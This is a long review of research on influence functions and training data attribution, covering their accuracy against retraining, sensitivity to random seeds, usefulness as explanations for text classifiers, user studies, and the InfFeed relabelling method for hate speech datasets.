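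Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, examined how the accuracy of influence estimates changes as networks grow. They first trained a network on Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, keeping it small enough to invert the Hessian exactly. For the test flower with the highest loss, the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Switching from the exact Hessian to an approximate solver made only a small difference, so the solver was not the main source of error.

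They also retested Koh and Liang's small convolutional network. Even with weight decay, the Spearman correlation between estimated influence and the actual effect of retraining ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the test image. It was much lower for training images with unremarkable influence scores than for the most influential ones.

For each larger network, they picked two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The networks are ordered roughly from shallow to deep.

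| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The correlations tend to fall with depth, but each was calculated for a single test image. Weight decay didn't always raise the correlation. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's correlation for the image with the highest loss was 0.69 without weight decay and 0.42 with it.

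On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations between influence estimates and retraining results were below 0.15 for two test images. However, the comparison was unreliable at this scale. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes through the full data, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

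### Was the test at fault?

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that part of the apparent fragility came from how researchers had measured it. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found that width and depth had no statistically significant effect on the correlation between influence estimates and retraining results. They attributed their disagreement with Basu and colleagues to having repeated the experiment.

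They also questioned the use of Spearman correlation as the measure. In one comparison, two networks both had a correlation of about 0.85, although the predictions tracked the actual changes well for one and deviated widely for the other. They also questioned the shortcut of continuing training from the finished model. During this retraining, the test loss settled smoothly for the small Iris network but jumped about for a network trained on MNIST. The jumps suggested that the MNIST model had left its original minimum, whereas the influence formula assumes that it stays nearby.

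These objections weaken the evidence that depth and width alone make the estimates inaccurate, but they don't show that the estimates are accurate for larger networks. When Epifano and colleagues tested three networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, repeating each experiment ten times, only the smallest network on MNIST had a significant correlation. The estimates became much less accurate as the number of parameters grew, much like Basu and colleagues had found. Epifano and colleagues concluded that flawed tests cannot show the explanations to be inaccurate, but by the same reasoning such tests aren't evidence of accuracy either.

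### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the causes of the mismatch. They turned full retraining into the influence calculation in five steps and measured how much each step changed the network's outputs.

| Change to the procedure | Resulting difference |
|---|---|
| Start from the finished model instead of the original starting values | Warm-start gap |
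| Penalise movement away from the finished model, as damping does | Proximity gap |
| Train towards the finished model's own predictions instead of the labels | Non-convergence gap |
| Replace the network with a straight-line approximation | Linearisation error |
| Solve the resulting equation only approximately | Solver error |

The warm-start gap arises because a network with more parameters than training examples has many equally good minima, and its starting values determine which one it reaches. The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop training early. If they then remove a post and continue training, most of the change may come from the extra training. Using the model's own predictions as targets prevents this, because the model already fits those targets perfectly, so only the removal can change it.

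Bae and colleagues ran this analysis on logistic regression, several image networks and a small language model, removing 20 random training examples one at a time. For logistic regression, all five differences were small. For the neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps caused most of the mismatch, while the linearisation and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller. In the language model, which they trained for only ten passes through the data, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

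The procedure after the first three changes is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ stand for the finished model's parameters and *f*(xᵢ, θ) for the network's output on training input xᵢ. To remove example *z*, the PBRF finds the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) − (1/n) ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term uses the Bregman divergence *D* to measure how far the new outputs have moved from the old ones. With cross-entropy loss, minimising this term amounts to training on the finished model's own predicted probabilities. The second term falls as the loss on *z* rises, so minimising it pushes the model to forget that example. The third term keeps the parameters close to their original values, where λ is the damping.

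The PBRF describes the finished hate speech classifier after a small adjustment that partly undoes one training post's effect and leaves the predictions for other posts almost unchanged, rather than a classifier trained without that post.

Influence scores matched this quantity much better than they matched retraining. These are the Spearman correlations on MNIST:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the finished model | PBRF |
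|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals per network, each correlation is imprecise, but the PBRF column is the highest in every row. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile, and that they accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining. They argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less useful for predicting what will happen after changing the data and retraining, because any gap between the PBRF and retraining is then a prediction error.

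The analysis also found that more damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors but widens the proximity gap. Removing more examples sharply increases the linearisation error. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with network depth.

### Influence fades as training continues

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examined the formula's assumptions and found that the lack of a bowl-shaped loss matters less than many had feared. The paper proved that if the gradient is zero at the finished model's parameters and the Hessian has an inverse, then a slightly reweighted loss also has a zero-gradient point nearby, and the influence formula approximates its position. However, retraining may never reach that point.

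Their more serious concern was that two training runs can drift apart, even with the same starting values and the same batches. Suppose that one run gives a training example slightly less weight than the other. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the resulting difference in parameters as a recursion. In simplified form, with *r* for the difference per unit of weight removed and η for the learning rate, it is

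rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH) rₜ + η ∇ℓ(z)

The last term appears only in steps that use the example *z*. The first term carries the existing difference forward. At each step, it shrinks the difference where the loss curves upwards and increases it where the loss curves downwards. A difference that grows by 0.5% per step becomes almost 150 times as large over 1,000 steps.

Once two training runs are far apart, a straight-line estimate no longer predicts where the second run will end, even if its slope was exactly right at the start. Schioppa and colleagues found, in BERT and an image network, that the difference between runs grew faster than linearly with the number of training steps, and that influence predictions became less accurate as training went on. They concluded that influence functions can predict the effect of fine-tuning a model on slightly changed data for a limited number of steps, but not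 the result of retraining in general.

Damping may do little to correct downward curvature. In one image network, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the damping was around 0.0001. The damping would have to exceed about 5 to make every direction curve upwards, and that would wipe out most of the curvature information in the Hessian.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate differentiating through a sufficiently long training run, even if the loss isn't bowl-shaped. This doesn't contradict the fading that Schioppa and colleagues observed, because the proof concerns the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, while the retraining tests remove whole examples.

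### The effect of the random seed

Most developers don't keep the same starting values and data order when they retrain. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

expected error = (prediction − average result)² + variance between runs

A better attribution method can reduce the first part. The second part stays the same whatever the method.

Variation in loss between random seeds can be far larger than the effect of removing a single example. Suppose that removing a post lowers the loss on "I hate boomers" by 0.0005, and that this loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. For the effect to be two standard errors from zero, an experimenter would need to train about 80,000 models with the post and 80,000 without it.

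Nguyen, Seo and Oh measured this problem in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023), using data sets small enough to test every pair of training and test images. One set had 150 training digits and 900 test digits, or 135,000 pairs. They trained the model ten times on each version of the training data and kept five checkpoints from each run. For each pair, they calculated a p-value, the probability of measuring an effect at least this large if the true effect were zero.

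With a two-layer network on the digits, the average p-value for the actual effect of removing an image was 0.33 when the starting values varied, and 0.025 when they stayed fixed and only the order of the data varied. On 500 small photographs, the averages were 0.69 and 0.49, respectively. The effects of many training images were therefore indistinguishable from noise, even though each image was a much larger share of the data than a post is in a typical hate speech data set.

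Larger models were noisier. On the digits, with only the data order varying, the average p-value was 0.025 for the two-layer network, 0.37 for a three-layer network, and 0.79 for a vision transformer (an image model with an architecture similar to BERT's) fine-tuned with LoRA.

When Nguyen and colleagues averaged over the random variation, none of the attribution methods' scores correlated with the average effect of removal. One method, which scales all gradients to the same length, gave very stable scores for the digits even where the actual effects were unstable, so consistent scores across seeds don't prove accuracy. A minority of pairs had effects that stood out from the noise, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for those. Finding them requires many training runs, which influence functions are supposed to avoid.

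Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat variation between training runs as part of what attribution should predict, so they ask how removing a training point changes the distribution of losses across runs rather than the loss of one model. In a small regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another barely moved the average, so an ordinary influence score would rank that point low, but it made the models disagree much more with one another. They found similar cases among handwritten digits and confirmed them by retraining.

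### Near-exact predictions for a fixed run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids variance between runs by fixing the random seed. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 when they removed random subsets of 1% of the data, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the actual losses in absolute terms, whereas scores from the older methods TRAK and EK-FAC had to be rescaled to be plotted on the same chart.

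The gap was even larger for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned using LoRA. MAGIC reached 0.97, while the older methods did no better than chance. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the older methods, because researchers usually use them to predict the average over many seeds rather than the result of a single run. Still, MAGIC's result shows that the effect of removing data from a fine-tuning run can be highly predictable when the seed is fixed.

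*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested. It attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and to a more fundamental problem, which is that a change in parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour. MAGIC avoids the first two problems because it needs neither an inverse Hessian nor a model at its minimum. The third largely remains, because a forecast of the loss may reveal little about what a language model will write.

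MAGIC's accuracy falls as the removed sets grow from 1% to 20% of the data, because its predictions are still straight-line estimates.

Methods that follow the training run but need less computation lose accuracy in other ways. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified the errors of such methods, excluding MAGIC. The largest error arose when the assumed training set-up differed from the actual one. Methods such as TracIn assume plain gradient steps, whereas AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, adapts the step size for each parameter. They corrected this error with a version designed for AdamW. The remaining error depended mainly on the learning rate and the length of the run.

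### Long runs and short windows

MAGIC can fail too if the training run is long enough. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. It then used MAGIC to attribute the loss on held-out arithmetic problems to blocks of 512 tokens.

As the calculation worked backwards through the 86-million-parameter model's full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵³ over the whole run, far more than standard single-precision arithmetic can hold. Almost 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the derivative fixed the arithmetic, but the predictions were still poor, with an LDS of only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each LDS is based on just 12 retraining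 runs, too few to distinguish it from zero.

Influence estimates matched retraining much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the 152-million-parameter model, trained each for 100 more steps on new text, and estimated influence over only those steps. They checked the estimates by removing 48 random sets of blocks and retraining from the same checkpoint. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four 100-step windows and at least 0.99 in three of them. Gradient similarity scored close to zero in the windows where they tried it.

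With the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when the window was extended to 400 steps. This run also used a smaller batch size to keep the amount of data constant, so the number of steps may not be the only cause. The result still fits the fading that Schioppa and colleagues described.

Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or training algorithm and scored the same blocks again, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was never above 0.09. A block ranked near the top in one run was about as likely as any other to rank near the top in the next.

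The lists of individual blocks didn't carry over between runs, but patterns across types of text were more stable. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When all the worked examples were deleted during a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, whereas it solved 148 after a random selection of the same size was deleted.

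### Fine-tuning a small text classifier

Most studies that feed influence scores back into training use a small classifier built on a model such as BERT. This has some advantages over training from scratch, because every run starts from the same pretrained parameters and is short. Three passes through 15,000 posts in batches of 32 take about 1,400 steps, compared with more than 30,000 in the run where MAGIC failed. MAGIC's success with Gemma-2B shows that a fine-tuning run can be predictable.

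Other features of the setting make the estimates less likely to match retraining. A classifier with 14.7 million adjustable parameters trained on 15,000 posts has many possible minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. They often train with AdamW, and the newly added output layer starts from random values. Starting from the same pretrained model doesn't remove the noise, since the transformer that Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned was the noisiest model in their tests. The 1,400 training steps also far exceed the 100-step windows in which Lee and colleagues found high accuracy, although estimates may stay accurate for more steps when fine-tuning with a small learning rate.

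Developers of a hate speech classifier can test how accurate the scores are for their own model, which results for digits, photographs and arithmetic can't establish. They could fine-tune it again in 50 short runs with the same seed, leaving out a different random set of 150 posts each time, and calculate the LDS. With 50 sets, chance alone typically produces correlations of up to about 0.14 in either direction for a single test post, so an LDS near 0.2 would be weak evidence that the scores are accurate and one near 0.9 would be strong evidence. Repeating the test with new seeds would show whether the scores apply to the next model as well as the current one.

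The test should also match how the developers will use the scores. If they plan to change a few labels and briefly continue training the current classifier, their use is close to the conditions where Schioppa and colleagues expect influence functions to work. If they plan to change thousands of labels and retrain from scratch with a new seed, the straight-line approximation becomes less accurate and the noise between runs returns. In that case, they need to test by changing labels in bulk and retraining over several seeds, because scores that accurately predict the effect of removing 150 posts may not predict the effect of changing thousands of labels.

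## Do influential training examples explain a prediction?

A good explanation is faithful and useful. It is faithful if the training posts it lists shaped the prediction, and useful if seeing them helps a person understand the model or judge its output better. A list can look convincing without being faithful. For example, ten posts beginning with "I hate" might seem to explain why the classifier labelled "I hate boomers" as hateful, even if the model had learned the label from something else.

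### Influential examples and highlighted words

Han and colleagues made an early comparison between influential examples and word highlighting. They fine-tuned BERT for sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), using 10,000 training examples for each task. To highlight words, they used gradients to score how strongly each word counted for or against the model's prediction.

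The first check on the influence scores was to retrain the model with some training examples removed. Removing the 10% most helpful to a prediction lowered the model's confidence in it by 6% on average for the sentiment task and by 12% for the inference task. Removing a random 10% lowered it by less than 2% for sentiment and barely changed it for inference.

To compare the two kinds of explanation, they deleted one word from the test input and recalculated the influence scores. This table gives the average share of the ten most influential examples that stayed on the list:

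| Deleted word | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Counted most for the prediction | 65% | 46% |
| Had a middling score | 84% | 79% |
| Counted most against the prediction | 76% | 33% |

The two methods agreed for sentiment, where deleting the word that most supported the prediction changed the list of influential training examples most. They disagreed for inference, where deleting the word that counted most against the prediction changed the list most. Han and colleagues suggested that influence functions may suit inference better because the answer depends on how several words relate, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which method is right.

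Their best argument for influential examples was a case where the model was right for a doubtful reason. It correctly judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". In all of the most influential training examples, the two sentences shared most of their words, and in one they were identical. None of these examples involved managers or the passive voice. This suggested that the model was relying on word overlap instead of grammar.

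Han and colleagues then plotted each training example's influence against its word overlap. For test sentences designed to expose this shortcut, training examples with high overlap were concentrated among the most helpful and the most harmful. The pattern was about five times weaker for ordinary sentences. It also weakened sharply when the researchers added "not" to the second sentence, and training examples containing negation became more influential.

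They warned that finding a shortcut among the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model uses it. They also knew to look for word overlap, because earlier research had identified it as a likely shortcut.

### Removing a property from the training data

Sindlinger and colleagues later ran a more controlled test. They chose a property that a language model can learn, such as a grammatical rule, and removed every training sentence that their filters flagged as having it. They trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. If only the first model learned the property, it probably did so from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence scores for the first model identified those sentences.

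They repeated this for training sets of several sizes. The grammar tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the incorrect "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Four constructions were tested:

- **Reflexives** are words such as "himself", which must match the noun they refer to.
- **Quantifiers after "there"** are words such as "few" in "There are few cars". "There are all cars" is wrong.
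- **Negative polarity items** are words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore".
- **Wh-questions** have word-order rules that allow "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?".

Removing the relevant sentences from the largest training set lowered accuracy on negative polarity items from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Filtering for quantifiers had little effect on the larger models, possibly because the filters missed some sentences. To account for this, Sindlinger and colleagues calculated influence only for test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

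They also tested facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, by removing sentences that mention both Warsaw and Poland. They removed sentences with only one of the two names too, unless that name was very common. This test was weaker, because filtering lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points. The test required facts that the full model got right and the filtered model did not, and only 52 facts in one collection of texts and 261 in Wikipedia qualified.

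To rank training sentences, they subtracted each one's influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one. This should cancel out whatever the two sentences share. The table gives the share of the top ten training sentences that had the target property, using the best of three influence methods:

| Property | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | up to 86% |
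| Wh-questions, negative polarity items | up to 51% |
| Reflexives | 30% |
| Facts, mixed collection of texts | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was the weakest throughout.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared these results with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. BM25 found reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on wh-questions, but did worse on everything else. Its success on reflexives and its poor result on facts are partly due to the subtraction. If two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", subtracting their scores leaves a search for "himself", which is what the test scores. If they differ only in "France" and "Germany", it leaves a search for "France", which finds thousands of sentences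 that don't mention Paris. BM25 did much better on facts when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. The results therefore don't show that influence functions beat keyword search at finding facts, and earlier studies found that keyword search did better.

### What the other retrieved sentences had in common

Most of the retrieved sentences that lacked the target property were still related to the query. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" also links a pronoun to a male noun. For negative polarity items, some retrieved sentences contained a negation but no polarity item, or the reverse.

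For facts, the retrieved sentences were often less closely related to the prediction. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attributed these fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Other retrieved sentences stated the same relation for a different country or contained a phrase like "capital of" with neither name.

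These sentences may still be faithful explanations. A model could learn to answer "France" partly because France is a common answer, and a sentence that mentions only France would then have contributed. Sindlinger and colleagues mention a related result from *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, in which removing the most influential sentences that lacked the tested construction lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. However, Sindlinger and colleagues chose their categories of related sentences by inspecting what the method had retrieved, and words such as "his" are so common that some matches could be due to chance.

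Subtracting the influence on an incorrect counterpart was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items, because ranking by the correct sentence alone did not reliably bring up the right training data. A moderator reviewing a real post has no such counterpart unless someone writes one. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) points to a similar difficulty for readers, who can interpret influential examples in two ways because the examples don't show which alternative the prediction should be compared with. A list of posts might explain why the classifier called the boomers post hateful rather than normal, or hateful rather than offensive, and the moderator can't tell which from the list alone.

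Spam filtering resembles hate speech detection more than this test does. In *AIDE* (2024), Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues planted rules in a set of text messages and checked whether the explanations revealed them. For example, they added 110 French messages to data that had none and labelled 88 of them as spam. For French test messages, 93% of the training messages that influence functions listed as supporting the prediction were French spam. For a rule that labelled short messages with a question mark as spam, the figure was only 52%. French messages share words that appear nowhere else in the data, so superficial similarity is enough to find them.

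### Why generic and superficially similar texts rank high

Part of the reason is in the formula. For a logistic regression with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, Koh and Liang showed that the influence score is

−y(test) y(z) · (1 − p(test)) · (1 − p(z)) · x(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ x(z)

where *y* is an example's label, *x* is the list of numbers that represents its text, and *p* is the probability the model gives to its label. The last factor measures how similar the two texts are after correcting for curvature. It covers everything the texts share, so a training post can score high because it has the same topic, phrasing or format as the test post, even if none of these makes a post hateful.

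The factor 1 − p(z) gives more weight to training examples that the model fits badly. If the model gives one post's label a probability of 0.95 and another's 0.10, the factors are 0.05 and 0.90, so the second post counts 18 times as much when both are equally similar to the test post. Mislabelled and ambiguous posts can therefore appear in explanations for many unrelated inputs. Nematov and colleagues found that standard influence functions returned some of the same outliers for very different inputs, both in their spam data and in a set of dog and fish pictures.

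*RelatIF* (2020) proposed ranking examples by relative influence instead, which gives less weight to examples with a high loss. This makes the lists more specific to each input, but it can hide informative examples. In the spam test, no more than 59% of the training messages that RelatIF listed in support followed the planted rule, and for one rule only 22% did. The messages affected by the rules often had high losses. The same could happen with hate speech, where posts that annotators disagree about are often hard for a model to fit. Ranking these posts lower could hide the examples that would show a moderator how the annotators had handled similar cases.

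*AIDE*, Nematov and colleagues' own method, keeps outliers if they resemble the test input and chooses varied examples. It also separates examples by label and by whether they support the prediction. In the planted-rule test, 88% to 99% of its supporting examples followed the rule.

Language models that write text pose a further problem, because the loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens. A training text can score high by helping to predict parts of the passage that don't matter to the person seeking an explanation. *Concept Influence* describes a model that responded to a question about revenge with advice on using a weapon, but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The researchers grouped by theme the training data that standard influence functions ranked as most influential, and the themes included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

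### Replacing the loss with a concept

*Concept Influence* avoids this by asking a different question. Instead of the loss on a particular response, it measures influence on how strongly the model represents a chosen concept, such as "evil". Researchers represent the concept as a direction *v* in the model's internal activity, which they can find, for example, by training a simple classifier on that activity. If *a*(x) is the list of activations at one layer for input *x*, then the strength of the concept is the dot product *f*(x) = *v*ᵀ*a*(x). The score becomes

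−∇f(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A positive score means that giving the training example more weight would strengthen the concept. Only the first factor has changed, so the method still needs the inverse Hessian and a gradient for each training example. For the revenge question, the top themes were now slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality.

To test the rankings, the researchers fine-tuned language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on data that was half benign and half harmful (bad medical advice, for example). They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained the models, and had another language model rate them for evil and sycophancy. On all four data sets, removing examples by Concept Influence reduced these traits more than removing them by standard influence. Both methods took about the same time, roughly 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, not counting the inverse Hessian.

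Vector Filter, a much simpler method, took one minute. It ranks training examples only by how strongly they activate the concept, without estimating the effect of training. It sometimes failed when the harmful data looked very different from the test questions, as with mathematical solutions with mistakes. But it did best on a real collection of conversations. A model trained on the 5% of the data that it ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, and its evil rating was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3.

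A ranking can thus be useful for filtering data without accurately describing what training did. Concept Influence is also limited to concepts that someone has thought to look for. A developer could define a direction for age-based attacks on people and look for the training posts that strengthened it, but if the classifier was actually responding to the word "hate", the method wouldn't reveal that.

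### What people do with influential examples

Few experiments have measured whether influential examples improve people's decisions. The most direct is in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), for which Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained some image classifiers to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a tag added to the pictures. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group knew that irrelevant signals might be present and the other did not.

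Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw influential training images, highlighted pixels, or scores for concepts such as floppy ears. These are the median ratings:

| Shown to participants | Sound model, not warned | Defective model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Defective model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
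| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With influential images, the median was 3 in every condition. The images made unwarned participants more doubtful, but they doubted sound and defective models equally. Only warned participants who saw concept scores clearly rejected the defective model. Adebayo and colleagues also found that influence functions can reveal a known signal if the user picks a test image that contains it. This fits Han and colleagues' success with word overlap, a signal they already suspected.

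The experiment is limited evidence about influence functions. Adebayo and colleagues made the calculation feasible by computing influence on a simpler model trained to imitate the network, so the images may not have been the ones that influenced the original. The task also used pictures, which people can take in faster than a list of posts.

Other studies measured trust or opinion. In *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues let users inspect training data with different levels of influence. Seeing the data increased trust in the predictions only when the examples were highly influential and the model performed well. Trust didn't rise for the poor model, which is encouraging, but more trust doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

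Nematov and colleagues showed explanations from *AIDE* to 33 volunteers, from master's students to professors. Nearly nine in ten agreed that the explanation helped them understand a correct prediction. For a wrong prediction, 88% of the more experienced participants agreed, but only 67% of the others. The study didn't test participants' understanding. It also didn't compare *AIDE* with another method, because Nematov and colleagues worried that participants would guess which one they were supposed to prefer.

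Practitioners rarely use these explanations. For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who build or use machine-learning systems, mostly in high-risk fields such as health care and recruitment. None had heard of training data attribution. Developers liked the idea because they already spent much of their time finding faults in data. People who only used the systems were less interested in training data, and a doctor called looking at it a luxury that takes time. A content moderator with a long queue of posts would probably also lack the time.

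One developer doubted that a single training example could explain much about a model trained on a large data set. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey that supports this view. In it, 31 model developers set up a tool for investigating errors in a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model. Nobody chose to see only one training example, and 64% of the choices were for ten, the maximum. Developers were split on whether the tool should show the effect of removing examples, giving them more weight or changing their labels. Their preference often depended on what they thought had caused the error. The survey recorded what developers wanted, but did not test whether it would help them fix the model.

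In 2020, Han and colleagues called for research on how users interpret influential examples. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023), which presents another way to trace predictions to training data, still listed user studies as future work. None of the user studies above involved hate speech, irony or stance. Testing whether explanations help moderators make correct decisions would be difficult for these tasks, because people disagree about which decisions are correct. Researchers could instead ask moderators to predict how the classifier will label new posts, then check those predictions against its actual labels. They should also test whether influential posts help moderators more than posts that are merely similar in wording or meaning. Similar posts take much less computation to find, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study of image classifiers in which highlighting pixels helped people no more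 than showing the most similar training images.

A company that shows influential examples to a regulator, or to a user appealing a decision, could manipulate which examples appear. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) showed that someone who controls training can produce a model with nearly the same accuracy but very different influence scores. With simple image classifiers, they could move 64% to 88% of randomly chosen training images to the top of the ranking while losing no more than three percentage points of accuracy.

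## How does InfFeed change labels, and do its predictions improve?

InfFeed counts the labels of influential training posts as votes on another post's label, without a human moderator reading the posts. Banerjee and colleagues report that the method raises macro F1 by up to 4% over earlier methods, but that figure combines the effects of changing labels and training in two stages. When both models train in two stages, changing the labels adds 1.3 percentage points on average, and the test sets of 500 examples are too small to rule out chance as the cause.

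### From influence scores to new labels

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Divide the training data into a voting set and a relabelling set.
2. Fine-tune a classifier on the voting set.
3. For each post in the relabelling set, find the 100 posts in the voting set that the classifier represents most similarly.
4. Compute the influence score of each of these 100 posts on the classifier's loss for the post in question.
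5. Let the K most influential posts vote on its label, either equally or with weights.
6. Fine-tune the classifier further on the relabelling set with its revised labels, and keep the version with the lowest loss on a separate validation set.

Banerjee and colleagues motivate the method with posts on which annotators disagree, but the algorithm doesn't use information about disagreement. It holds a vote on every post in the relabelling set, including those that all annotators labelled the same way. It never revises the voting set, so a wrong label there still counts in the votes. In describing the experimental settings, they give no value for K and no formula for the weights, which are presumably the sizes of the influence scores. On average, the votes changed about 5% of the labels.

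InfFeed gets its influence scores from FastIF, which scores only a shortlist of nearest neighbours, so only those examples can vote. Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) tested in *FastIF* how many of the most influential examples in a training set of about 390,000 were on the shortlist. A shortlist of 50,000 contained close to 60% of them, and a shortlist of 5,000 about 20%. InfFeed's shortlist of 100 is 10% of its smallest voting set and 1.3% of its largest, the same fraction as 5,000 out of 390,000. If the shortlist works about as well for hate speech, InfFeed never scores most of the highly influential posts in its largest experiments. Its voters are the most influential of the nearest neighbours, so the method is closer to an ordinary nearest-neighbour vote than its description suggests.

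Computing influence scores is also the slow step. With a shortlist of 1,000, Guo and colleagues needed about three minutes per test example on one GPU. At that speed, relabelling 1,500 posts would take more than three days. InfFeed's shorter list should be faster, but a vote among the nearest neighbours, without scoring them, would take almost no time.

### Datasets and sample sizes

Banerjee and colleagues tested InfFeed on six datasets. Three have no convenient short name, so the table uses the first author's.

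| Dataset | Task | Examples | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hate speech | 20,148 | Hateful, offensive, normal |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 24,802 | Hate speech, offensive, normal |
| WT-WT | Stance | 51,284 | Support, refute, comment, unrelated |
| Mohammad | Stance | 4,163 | Favour, against, neither |
| Van Hee | Irony | 3,000 | Three kinds of irony, not ironic |
| iSarcasm | Sarcasm | 4,484 | Sarcastic, not sarcastic |

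They used two models, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They didn't train on the full datasets but drew samples of three sizes:

| Sample | Voting set | Relabelling set | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 500 |
| 6,000 | 4,200 | 800 | 500 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 500 |

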